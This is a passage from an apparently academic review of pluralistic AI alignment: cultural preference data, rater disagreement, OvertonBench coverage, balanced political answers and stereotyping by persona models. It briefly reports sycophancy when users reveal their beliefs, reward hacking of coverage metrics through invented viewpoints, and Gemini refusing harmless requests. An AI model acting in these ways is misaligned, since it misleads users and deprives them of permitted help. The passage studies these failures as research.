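*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested Community Alignment as a baseline for its own dataset of about 500,000 synthetic preference examples, based on the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. Training on Community Alignment moved a Llama model moderately closer to India's average cultural profile but not to Brazil's. People in India judged the PLURAL-trained model's answers more typical of their country's values 62% of the time. In Brazil, the figure was 52%, not significantly different from chance. Zhang and colleagues found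 most of the variation within countries, but this test compares national averages, so it does not show how well Community Alignment captures minorities within a country.

The same experiment shows how training can discard differences present in the data. From the preferences in PLURAL, a simple classifier could identify a person's country, out of five, 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But after DPO training on each country's data, the models preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural profiles. Supervised fine-tuning preserved 30%.

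Whom developers ask also matters. Developers sometimes have an AI system predict most people's choices and pay for human labels on only a few. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proves that allocating the human labels to maximise average accuracy can leave one group badly represented, even when the budget could have met every group's needs. In tests with simulated people, the paper's method gave priority to a chosen group and to the people whose preferences the AI predicted worst. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, it closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between training on AI labels alone and on true labels alone.

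### Different raters and ways of handling disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied what happens after people have seen varied responses. They generated answers to gender-related prompts with an uncensored model, sometimes telling it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality. Then 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

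Some disagreements followed demographic lines. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. These are differences in odds, so the ratings differed by less than the percentages might suggest. Participants within each group also disagreed considerably.

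The researchers trained seven small models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o mini scored the models' responses from 0 to 1. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Toxicity fell by 0.035 more after training on women's ratings than on men's.

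The choice of raters therefore changed the models, though only slightly. Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, but the scores reflect GPT-4o mini's standard. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the groups apparently applied different standards. Black users might not agree that the model trained on Black participants' ratings was worse.

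The way the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. They trained the models on toxicity ratings with five methods:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. Part of this difference could be due to the amount of data, since majority voting reduces about three ratings per answer to one. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all. If two people rate an answer's toxicity as 2 out of 5 and a third rates it as 5, the majority's rating is 2 but the average is 3, so the average preserves some of the third person's concern. Majority voting may also have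 done little better than using one person's rating because it breaks ties at random, and three people using a five-point scale often have no majority. Requiring unanimity discards roughly 85% of the answers, which probably explains much of its poor result.

This is evidence against discarding disagreement before training, but the researchers measured only how toxic the answers were and did not ask the raters to judge the trained models. Averaging helps reduce toxicity because one person's concern can move the model towards caution, which may suit most users. On the grief prompt, averaging everyone's ratings would still favour A, because the religious minority wants a different answer from the majority.

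## Whether people find their own views in pluralistic answers

A model that expresses one viewpoint per answer leaves somebody out every time. Overton pluralism instead puts several viewpoints into the same answer, much as the compromise C does for the grief prompt. Religious mourners would no longer depend on chance to see their own view, but every mourner would also have to read a view they don't share. Several research groups have tested whether people feel represented by such answers.

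### Counting viewpoints or counting people

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, introduced a test called OvertonBench. By their definition, an answer covers a viewpoint if most of the people who hold it feel that the answer represents their view. Viewpoint coverage is the fraction of viewpoints that meet this condition:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{y \in W} c_y$$

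W is the set of viewpoints that people hold on the question, and c_y is 1 if the answer covers viewpoint y and 0 if it doesn't. A weighted version takes account of s_y, the share of people who hold each viewpoint:

$$\text{Weighted coverage} = \sum_{y \in W} s_y\, c_y$$

One test question is whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Participants held six viewpoints. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted the need for regulation but also affirmed gun rights. An answer that represents only these two groups has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66. The table compares it with two other possible answers.

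| Viewpoints covered | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter laws only | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Stricter laws and the mixed position | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Everything except stricter laws | 0.83 | 0.39 |

How much small minorities count depends on the weighting. A developer who maximised weighted coverage would gain more from covering the largest group than from covering the other five combined. Under the unweighted measure, the 5% viewpoint counts as much as the 61% one, so an answer that fails most people can still score highly.

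Real answers also differ in this way. On climate policy, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 each covered one viewpoint out of four, so both scored 0.25. But o4-mini covered the viewpoint held by 80% of participants, while DeepSeek R1 covered one held by 5%.

### Ratings from 1,208 people

To find out which viewpoints people hold, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions, 15 on political controversies and 45 from the PRISM dataset on subjects such as religion, work and family. For each of three questions, a participant wrote a short statement of their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other people.

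An algorithm then grouped people with similar votes. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, which suggests that the groups have real differences of opinion but also share some views.

In practice, the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5, where 4 means "mostly represented". This can be stricter than their definition. A group with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 1 averages 3.25, so its viewpoint doesn't count as covered, even though three of its four members feel mostly represented.

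The eight models were in use in 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma. Their average coverage was 0.39, with little difference between the best (0.42) and the worst (0.35). On gun control, only o4-mini covered any viewpoints, and it covered the two in the example above.

The researchers also calculated coverage for all eight models together, counting a viewpoint as covered if at least one answer represented it. This raised coverage to 0.687, so almost a third of the viewpoints were not represented in any of the eight answers.

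Average weighted coverage was 0.48. A hypothetical model that represented only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, higher than seven of the eight real models. Low coverage therefore affects larger groups too, although ratings tended to rise slightly with group size (a correlation of 0.25).

The results for small groups depend on very few people. About 60 participants answered each question, so a viewpoint with 5% support had about three holders. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered one of four viewpoints, giving it a coverage of 0.25. About one participant (1.7%) held that viewpoint, so the score depended on that person's rating.

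For newer models, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings from their written statement and their ratings of other answers. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, all below o4-mini's 0.362. The predictions put the original models in roughly the right order, but individual scores could be well off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.329 with predicted ratings and 0.226 with people's actual ratings. The scores cover only models released by November 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

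### Neutral answers and answers people approve of

Models that seemed more politically neutral tended to have lower coverage, although a developer might expect them to represent more people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which people judged whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Across seven models and 15 questions, the correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41.

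One possible reason is that a bland, centrist answer doesn't seem slanted but represents few people's views, while an answer that clearly states several positions gives readers more to object to. But with only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure more directly what people gain or lose when an answer includes both sides. They asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on controversial issues such as abortion and school vouchers, and had each person rate four answers written by GPT-5.4. Some answers argued for one side, and others were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs.

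On a scale from 0 to 1, liberals' average approval was 0.75 for answers that took the liberal side, 0.48 for answers that took the conservative side and 0.69 for balanced answers. Conservatives' average approval was 0.47 for liberal answers, 0.74 for conservative answers and 0.68 for balanced answers. To compare a balanced answer with proportional sampling using these averages, suppose 80% of users are on the liberal side of an issue and 20% are on the conservative side.

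| Policy | Liberal side | Conservative side | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always argue the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Argue each side in proportion to its support | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Always give a balanced answer | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Compared with always taking the majority's side, the balanced answer, which includes both views, raises the minority's approval by 0.21 and lowers the majority's by 0.06. Proportional sampling, which varies the view from one answer to the next, lowers the majority's approval by almost as much but raises the minority's by only 0.05.

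Some losses were larger than the averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. On shifting police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these losses to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side. One participant who opposed school vouchers objected, "There are not two sides of this coin."

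Stray and colleagues criticise OvertonBench's measure because its score always rises as an answer adds perspectives, even if an addition makes another group like the answer less. The criticism is fair for a measure that only checks which views an answer contains. It is less convincing against the original human ratings, because people who dislike an addition can rate the whole answer lower.

Their own study simplifies each issue to two sides, while OvertonBench found as many as 19 viewpoints on a question. An answer with 19 paragraphs would be much harder to read. Participants rated answers to other people's Reddit questions, so their approval may not reflect what they would want when asking their own.

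### Training a model for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to include several perspectives without being asked. Their dataset contains about 31,000 social situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. A language model wrote most of these perspectives and people reviewed them. The trained model lists its perspectives first and then writes a summary for the user. Its reward has three parts:

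- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5, depends on the share of reference perspectives that the list matches. A separate model compares their meanings, and each listed perspective can match only one reference.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, depends on the share of listed perspectives that differ from one another.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, depends on whether the answer has the required layout.

Suppose an answer lists six perspectives that match four of ten reference perspectives, so its coverage is 40%. If two of the six repeat each other, five are distinct, so its uniqueness is 83%. The researchers' stepped scale gives 0.9 for that coverage and 0.2 for that uniqueness.

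The uniqueness reward is a diversity bonus. Without it, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, which the researchers interpret as a way to match more references. At the smaller weight they chose, the bonus stabilized answer length and coverage stayed about the same. When they gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, the share of distinct perspectives rose from 97.7% to 99.0%, but the coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five references because the larger bonus drew the model away from the views it was supposed to include.

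On the researchers' own test set, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.2 after training. The same model scored 27.3 when a prompt asked it for multiple perspectives, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same prompt. The test set came from the same source as the training data, which probably favoured the trained model. On OvertonBench's questions, which came from elsewhere, the trained model scored 0.428, the prompted version 0.337, and GPT-5.4 0.441.

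### Including a view and representing a person

The OvertonBench scores in this experiment cannot be compared with the original ones. The ratings of the new answers are predictions by Gemini 2.5 Flash, not participants' own ratings, and Fu and colleagues changed the model's instructions. They say the model originally had to assess whether a user would feel that the whole answer represented their view. Now it has to assess whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's view, and it must not mark an answer down just because it includes others.

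The researchers made the change because the original instructions often favoured answers that took one side, which put their models at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that the change alters what representation means, and present the result as an adjusted evaluation, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

The change weakens the claim that the model serves the user, because the new score measures how much exposure a viewpoint gets rather than how much the answer benefits the people who hold it. Suppose a religious mourner receives five perspectives on grief, one of them religious and clearly stated. Under the new instructions, the answer would probably earn a 4, which counts towards coverage. But the mourner might give it a 2, feeling that it treats their faith as one item on a list.

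Stray and colleagues asked people whether an answer included their view and whether they approved of it, and found that the two ratings were strongly correlated. However, the people themselves judged whether their view was included, rather than a model judging for them. The measured effect of balance also depended on the wording of the question. Moving from a one-sided to a balanced answer lowered fairness ratings by no more than 2% on average, but lowered approval by more. The best test would be to show the trained model's answers to people from each group and ask them whether their view is included and whether they approve.

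An answer can also mention something without giving it much weight. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined how models reason about clinical decisions where values conflict. On average, the models scored 0.86 for mentioning the relevant values but only 0.61 for spreading attention evenly across them. Uneven attention may be right when one value matters more, but the scores were almost the same when the researchers weighted the values by physicians' preferences.

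Coverage also depends on what a researcher counts. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by people and models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as different personas, its reviews covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews. Every model did considerably worse at covering whole perspectives, the combinations of points that individual reviewers made. A model can therefore mention nearly every topic people raise without reproducing any one person's view.

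### Minority opinions in public deliberation

Governments and citizens' assemblies sometimes collect thousands of written opinions and need a short summary of them. A model that writes this summary receives the opinions as input, so it doesn't have to infer which views exist.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether AI summaries of public opinion represent minority views. The researchers had 4,500 people write an opinion on a public question and rate a summary of other people's opinions. They used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion. They then collected 1,000 new opinions each on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans.

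Every summarising model represented the self-described minority less well than other participants. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These numbers look small partly because the lowest and highest ratings on the original five-point scale are only 0.5 apart on this one. On the original scale, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points and a gap of 0.02 is less than 0.2.

People may be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used an algorithm to find opinions that were unlike others on the same side or topic. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so those larger gaps were not just an effect of comparing a small group with a large one.

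The two methods mostly identified different people, and fewer than 10% of the people in either group were in both. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something fairly ordinary, often with some uncertainty, while many of the unusual opinions came from people who didn't consider themselves unusual. One participant, for example, argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The second method doesn't distinguish between leaving out a rare argument like this and leaving out a position that a fifth of the population holds.

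The gaps also rest on predicted ratings; the people whose opinions went into these summaries did not rate them. The trained judge's ratings matched people's ratings much better than those of general-purpose language models did, but the correlation was still only about 0.48.

### When users reveal their beliefs

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measure coverage with PluralEval, which splits people's contributions to online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. They found that coverage falls when the user's belief is revealed, and they attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

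Whether this harms the user depends on why they asked. A mourner who mentions their church probably wants the religious reply B, so a narrower answer is an improvement. Someone who mentions owning a gun while deciding how to vote on gun control may lose the opposing arguments they wanted to consider. Coverage falls in both cases, so a developer who wants to serve both kinds of user would also need to measure how closely an answer follows a stated preference.

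### Views that nobody holds

A simple count of viewpoints rises whenever a model adds another position, even one that nobody holds. OvertonBench avoids the most obvious version of this problem because it counts only viewpoints that participants expressed. But its formula doesn't penalize a model for inventing viewpoints, and neither does the coverage reward of Fu and colleagues. In the example with ten reference perspectives, the model could add a seventh perspective that matched none of the ten and lose no reward. Listing more positions also gives a model more chances to match a real one by luck.

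Wu and Bodhwani argue that evidence of coverage should come with evidence of validity, meaning that the relevant people hold the views or recognise them as defensible. One way to measure validity is to calculate the share of an answer's viewpoints that somebody holds. Suppose participants hold six positions on gun control, and an answer lists twelve positions, including five of those six. Its coverage is 5/6, or 0.83, but its validity is 5/12, or 0.42. An answer that lists two positions, both held by participants, has a coverage of 0.33 and a validity of 1.

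Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, apply a similar pair of measures to creative tasks. Coverage is the share of human responses that are close in meaning to a model response, and validity is the share of model responses that are close in meaning to a human one. When five models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 made their answers more random, which increased average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 and reduced validity from 0.97 to 0.92. A second sample of people scored 0.89 for coverage and 0.90 for validity, so the models still fell far short of human variety. They most often missed responses at the edges of the human range.

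The method would need changes before it could test political or religious views. It uses distances between embeddings, which often place opposite opinions close together, so a view that nobody holds could pass because it shares vocabulary with a common one. Votes or ratings from people would be more reliable. They could also show whether the people who hold a view accept the model's version of it or see it as a stereotype.

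A validity check can exclude small minorities if it relies on too few people. In a random sample of 60, about the number who answered each OvertonBench question, a view held by 1% of the population has a 55% chance of being missed entirely. The check would then treat a real viewpoint as an invented one. With 300 people, the chance falls to about 5%. Studies that check validity within each group would need a sample that large from every group. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that measured this form of pluralism for separate subgroups.

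## When representation of a group is only token

Representation is token when a group or its views get more exposure but the group's utility does not rise. For example, an answer can include a view that people hold without benefiting them.

Exposure and utility can change independently. Suppose a model always gives the secular reply A, which has no utility for religious mourners, and a developer considers four options.

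| | Religious mourners' utility rises | Religious mourners' utility stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious replies get more exposure | Give the religious reply B 20% of the time (utility 0.2) | Give a clichéd religious reply 20% of the time |
| Religious replies get no more exposure | Always give the compromise C (utility 0.7) | Keep giving A |

The clichéd reply is token representation because it mentions faith in a way that is useless to believers. The compromise helps them a great deal, even though B never appears.

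Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, found a real case in which exposure rose but satisfaction fell. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Each person answered difficult questions about two short videos, with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. The assistant used standard American English for one video and the person's own dialect or slang for the other. Speakers of African American English trusted the standard-English assistant more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating, although these differences were small. Speakers of Queer slang had no overall preference. They felt more connected to the assistant that used slang, but it frustrated them more. GPT-4 wrote the dialect and slang versions, and some participants found them fake or mocking. Participants might have responded better to more authentic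 language or in a less formal task.

### How models flatten groups

Flattening means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that training a model to predict likely text causes flattening by favouring a group's most common answers. This explanation is incomplete, since a perfect predictor would reproduce rare answers at their true rate. Later training on pooled preferences may add to the effect. The researchers also point out that online text seldom records who wrote it. Outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written a passage that names a group.

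They tested both ideas with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four models to speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers per question. The models, tested in mid-2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B.

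One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. For each identity, the researchers compared the models' answers with group members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations, using six measures of similarity for each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Misportrayal is therefore not limited to minorities. The researchers suggest that others write much of the text about being White because White people seldom mention their own race. They found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it positively.

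Flattening was more widespread, with the models' answers varying less than people's for nearly every identity on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When speaking as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Human participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they".

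When the temperature was raised to 1.4, GPT-4 began producing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, but a gap remained. For brainstorming tasks, random personas with details such as a pet's name generally produced more variety than demographic labels did, so a developer who only wants varied ideas has little reason to use those labels.

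This is indirect evidence about utility, because the researchers measured how closely the answers resembled people's writing and did not ask members of each group to rate the answers.

### Newer models and exaggerated differences

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models by giving them survey respondents' demographic details and asking for each person's likely answers. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

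This can occur together with flattening, although the researchers present the two as opposites. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. Group membership explains 4% of the variation. If a model answers yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, the overall split is still fifty-fifty, so a measure of total variety does not change. But group membership now explains all of the variation, and the model's answers no longer represent the 40% of each group who disagreed with their own majority.

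The pattern depends on the task. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes. On a personality questionnaire, seven of the models produced answers that clustered more tightly than people's, and adding more personas did not fill the gaps. On moral questions, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation, so the models were not sorting personas into political camps. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested frontier models with personas based on individual participants, and the personas' choices varied 8 to 20 times less than the participants' own. With Anthropic's Opus, the personas' choices did not vary at all.

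Naming a group can move a model away from that group's opinions. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without a description of the person whose ratings they had to predict. Among models trained to follow instructions, the description "Black" made predictions less accurate for Black raters. For offensiveness, the added error was equivalent to moving about 30% of the predictions one point further from the real ratings on a five-point scale. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. The models also gave higher offensiveness ratings when told to answer as a woman, although women's real ratings were close to the average. Versions without instruction training moved closer to every group's ratings,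 so that training may be responsible.

People also misjudge groups they do not belong to. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares how well an open-weight model and people predict men's and women's judgements. People made larger errors about the other gender, especially when women predicted men's judgements, while the model's error was more stable. A model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for outsiders when no group members are available, but this does not make it a good substitute for the members.

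### Variety without regard to context

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. The Associated Press article *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* described images on social media showing a Black woman as a US founding father and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. The AP could not verify the prompts that produced them.

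Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) said the company had tuned its image generator to show a range of people because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts about particular historical settings. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

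The tuning increased the exposure of some ethnic groups, but Google's account contains no evidence on whether members of those groups benefited. A Black user may welcome variety in a picture of football players but gains little from a false picture of the founding fathers, which also hides the fact that Black people were excluded from power at the time. Pinterest's skin-tone experiments avoided this problem because they covered only fashion and beauty.

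### Accuracy and recognition

Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that accuracy is the wrong goal for depicting groups, although inaccuracy, as in the Gemini images, is a useful warning sign. They draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets its members interact as peers. On this view, a group has a claim to recognition when a society's depictions of the group lower its members' standing.

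Engelmann and Susser raise three problems with aiming for accuracy:

- **Unjust facts:** An image search that returns mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse" may match the workforce, yet still reinforce women's lower status.
- **Authority:** Someone has to decide which depiction is accurate. A company can consult a community but still choose the participants, limit the discussion and ignore the result.
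- **Disagreement:** Members of a group disagree with each other and change their minds, so any fixed target favours some members' account over others'.

The argument also shows a limit of group-conditional utility, which counts only what a group's members receive from a model. Religious mourners might be satisfied with every reply they get while the same model tells other users that faith is a sign of ignorance. The mourners' measured utility would be high, but the model would still lower their standing.

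Recognition is harder to use as a standard when developing a model. Fraser holds that no algorithm can calculate it, and Engelmann and Susser leave the judgement to public debate. That gives developers little guidance on what a model should produce in the meantime.

One reply is that measurable representation, even if imperfect, is better than erasure. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* distinguishes erasure, in which a group is almost absent from a model's output, from stereotyping, in which the group appears in a distorted form. Erasure is easy to overlook because it produces no offending answer. Counting how often a group appears can reveal the gap, and once a depiction exists, members can criticise it. Engelmann and Susser partly agree, since they count omission as a harm and value accuracy as a diagnostic tool. The reply gives a good reason to measure exposure, but it does not show that every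 depiction is better than none.

### Image scorers trained by communities

Representatives of disability organisations rated AI-generated images for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (November 2026). In early trials, some images infantilised a disabled person and others left out the disability altogether. The representatives found both kinds equally poor and could not consistently say which was worse.

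The study covers organisations for people with visual impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each of the three first collected 400 photographs showing how its community wanted others to see it. The researchers used descriptions of these photographs to generate about 300 images per community, and removed the most offensive ones. One designated representative from each organisation then rated the images from 1 to 5. The representatives had consulted widely beforehand. The one for visually impaired Kenyans spent three months consulting more than 50 community members.

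The researchers trained a separate scorer on each representative's ratings and tested it on 90 to 120 new images per community. They measured how closely the scorer's ranking of the images matched the representative's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Community | Same model without community training | Best standard image measure | Community scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
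| Visual impairment, Kenya | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Short stature, Kenya | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

If there were no ties, a score of 0.50 would mean that the scorer ordered 75% of pairs correctly, and 0.22 would mean 61%. The scorers clearly improved on the untrained model, but their advantage over the strongest standard measure overall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the representative for visually impaired Kenyans rerated some images six months later, the two sets agreed only moderately (0.54 on a different scale, on which the scorer reached 0.24). Some of the scorer's error therefore reflects changes in that person's judgement.

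The scorers were more useful for filtering out poor images. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the images that the representatives had rated 1 or 2, while the community scorers let through 20% to 50%. But the community scorers also rejected 10% to 31% of the good images.

The evidence on how much the communities differ is indirect. The scorers' accuracy varied, and so did the priorities behind the ratings. For example, the representative for visually impaired Kenyans wanted images to show learners with their hands correctly placed on a device and studying alongside sighted classmates. A direct test would apply one community's scorer to another's ratings. It could start with the two organisations for people with dwarfism, because they rated images from the same 40 test prompts.

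Using one rater per community also hides disagreement among its members. The researchers chose this design so that someone with the community's trust would speak for it, but the scorer learns only that person's judgement. The study did not measure variety either, so a filter could approve many nearly identical images. Using the scores as a training reward would add the risk of reward hacking.

### A test for token representation

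These studies suggest a test in which a developer trains a model with and without the diversity bonus, then asks members of the group to rate answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each one. The developer would report the change in exposure alongside the change in utility. Because a small study can miss a real gain in utility, the developer should decide in advance how large a gain would matter, and call the representation token only if the results rule out a gain of that size.

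The ratings should also be broken down by subgroup. Suppose three-quarters of religious mourners are Christian, and the bonus makes the model mention faith more often.

| | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention faith | 10% | 50% |
| Utility for Christian mourners | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Utility for mourners of other faiths | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average for all religious mourners | 0.30 | 0.40 |

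The group's average rises, so its representation is not token overall. But a quarter of its members are worse off, perhaps because the new replies are written as if everyone who prays is Christian.

To find out why, the developer could compare the model's religious replies with replies written by religious people. The model is probably reproducing a stereotype if its religious replies vary less than those people's replies do, but differ more from the replies it gives secular users than religious people's replies differ from secular people's.
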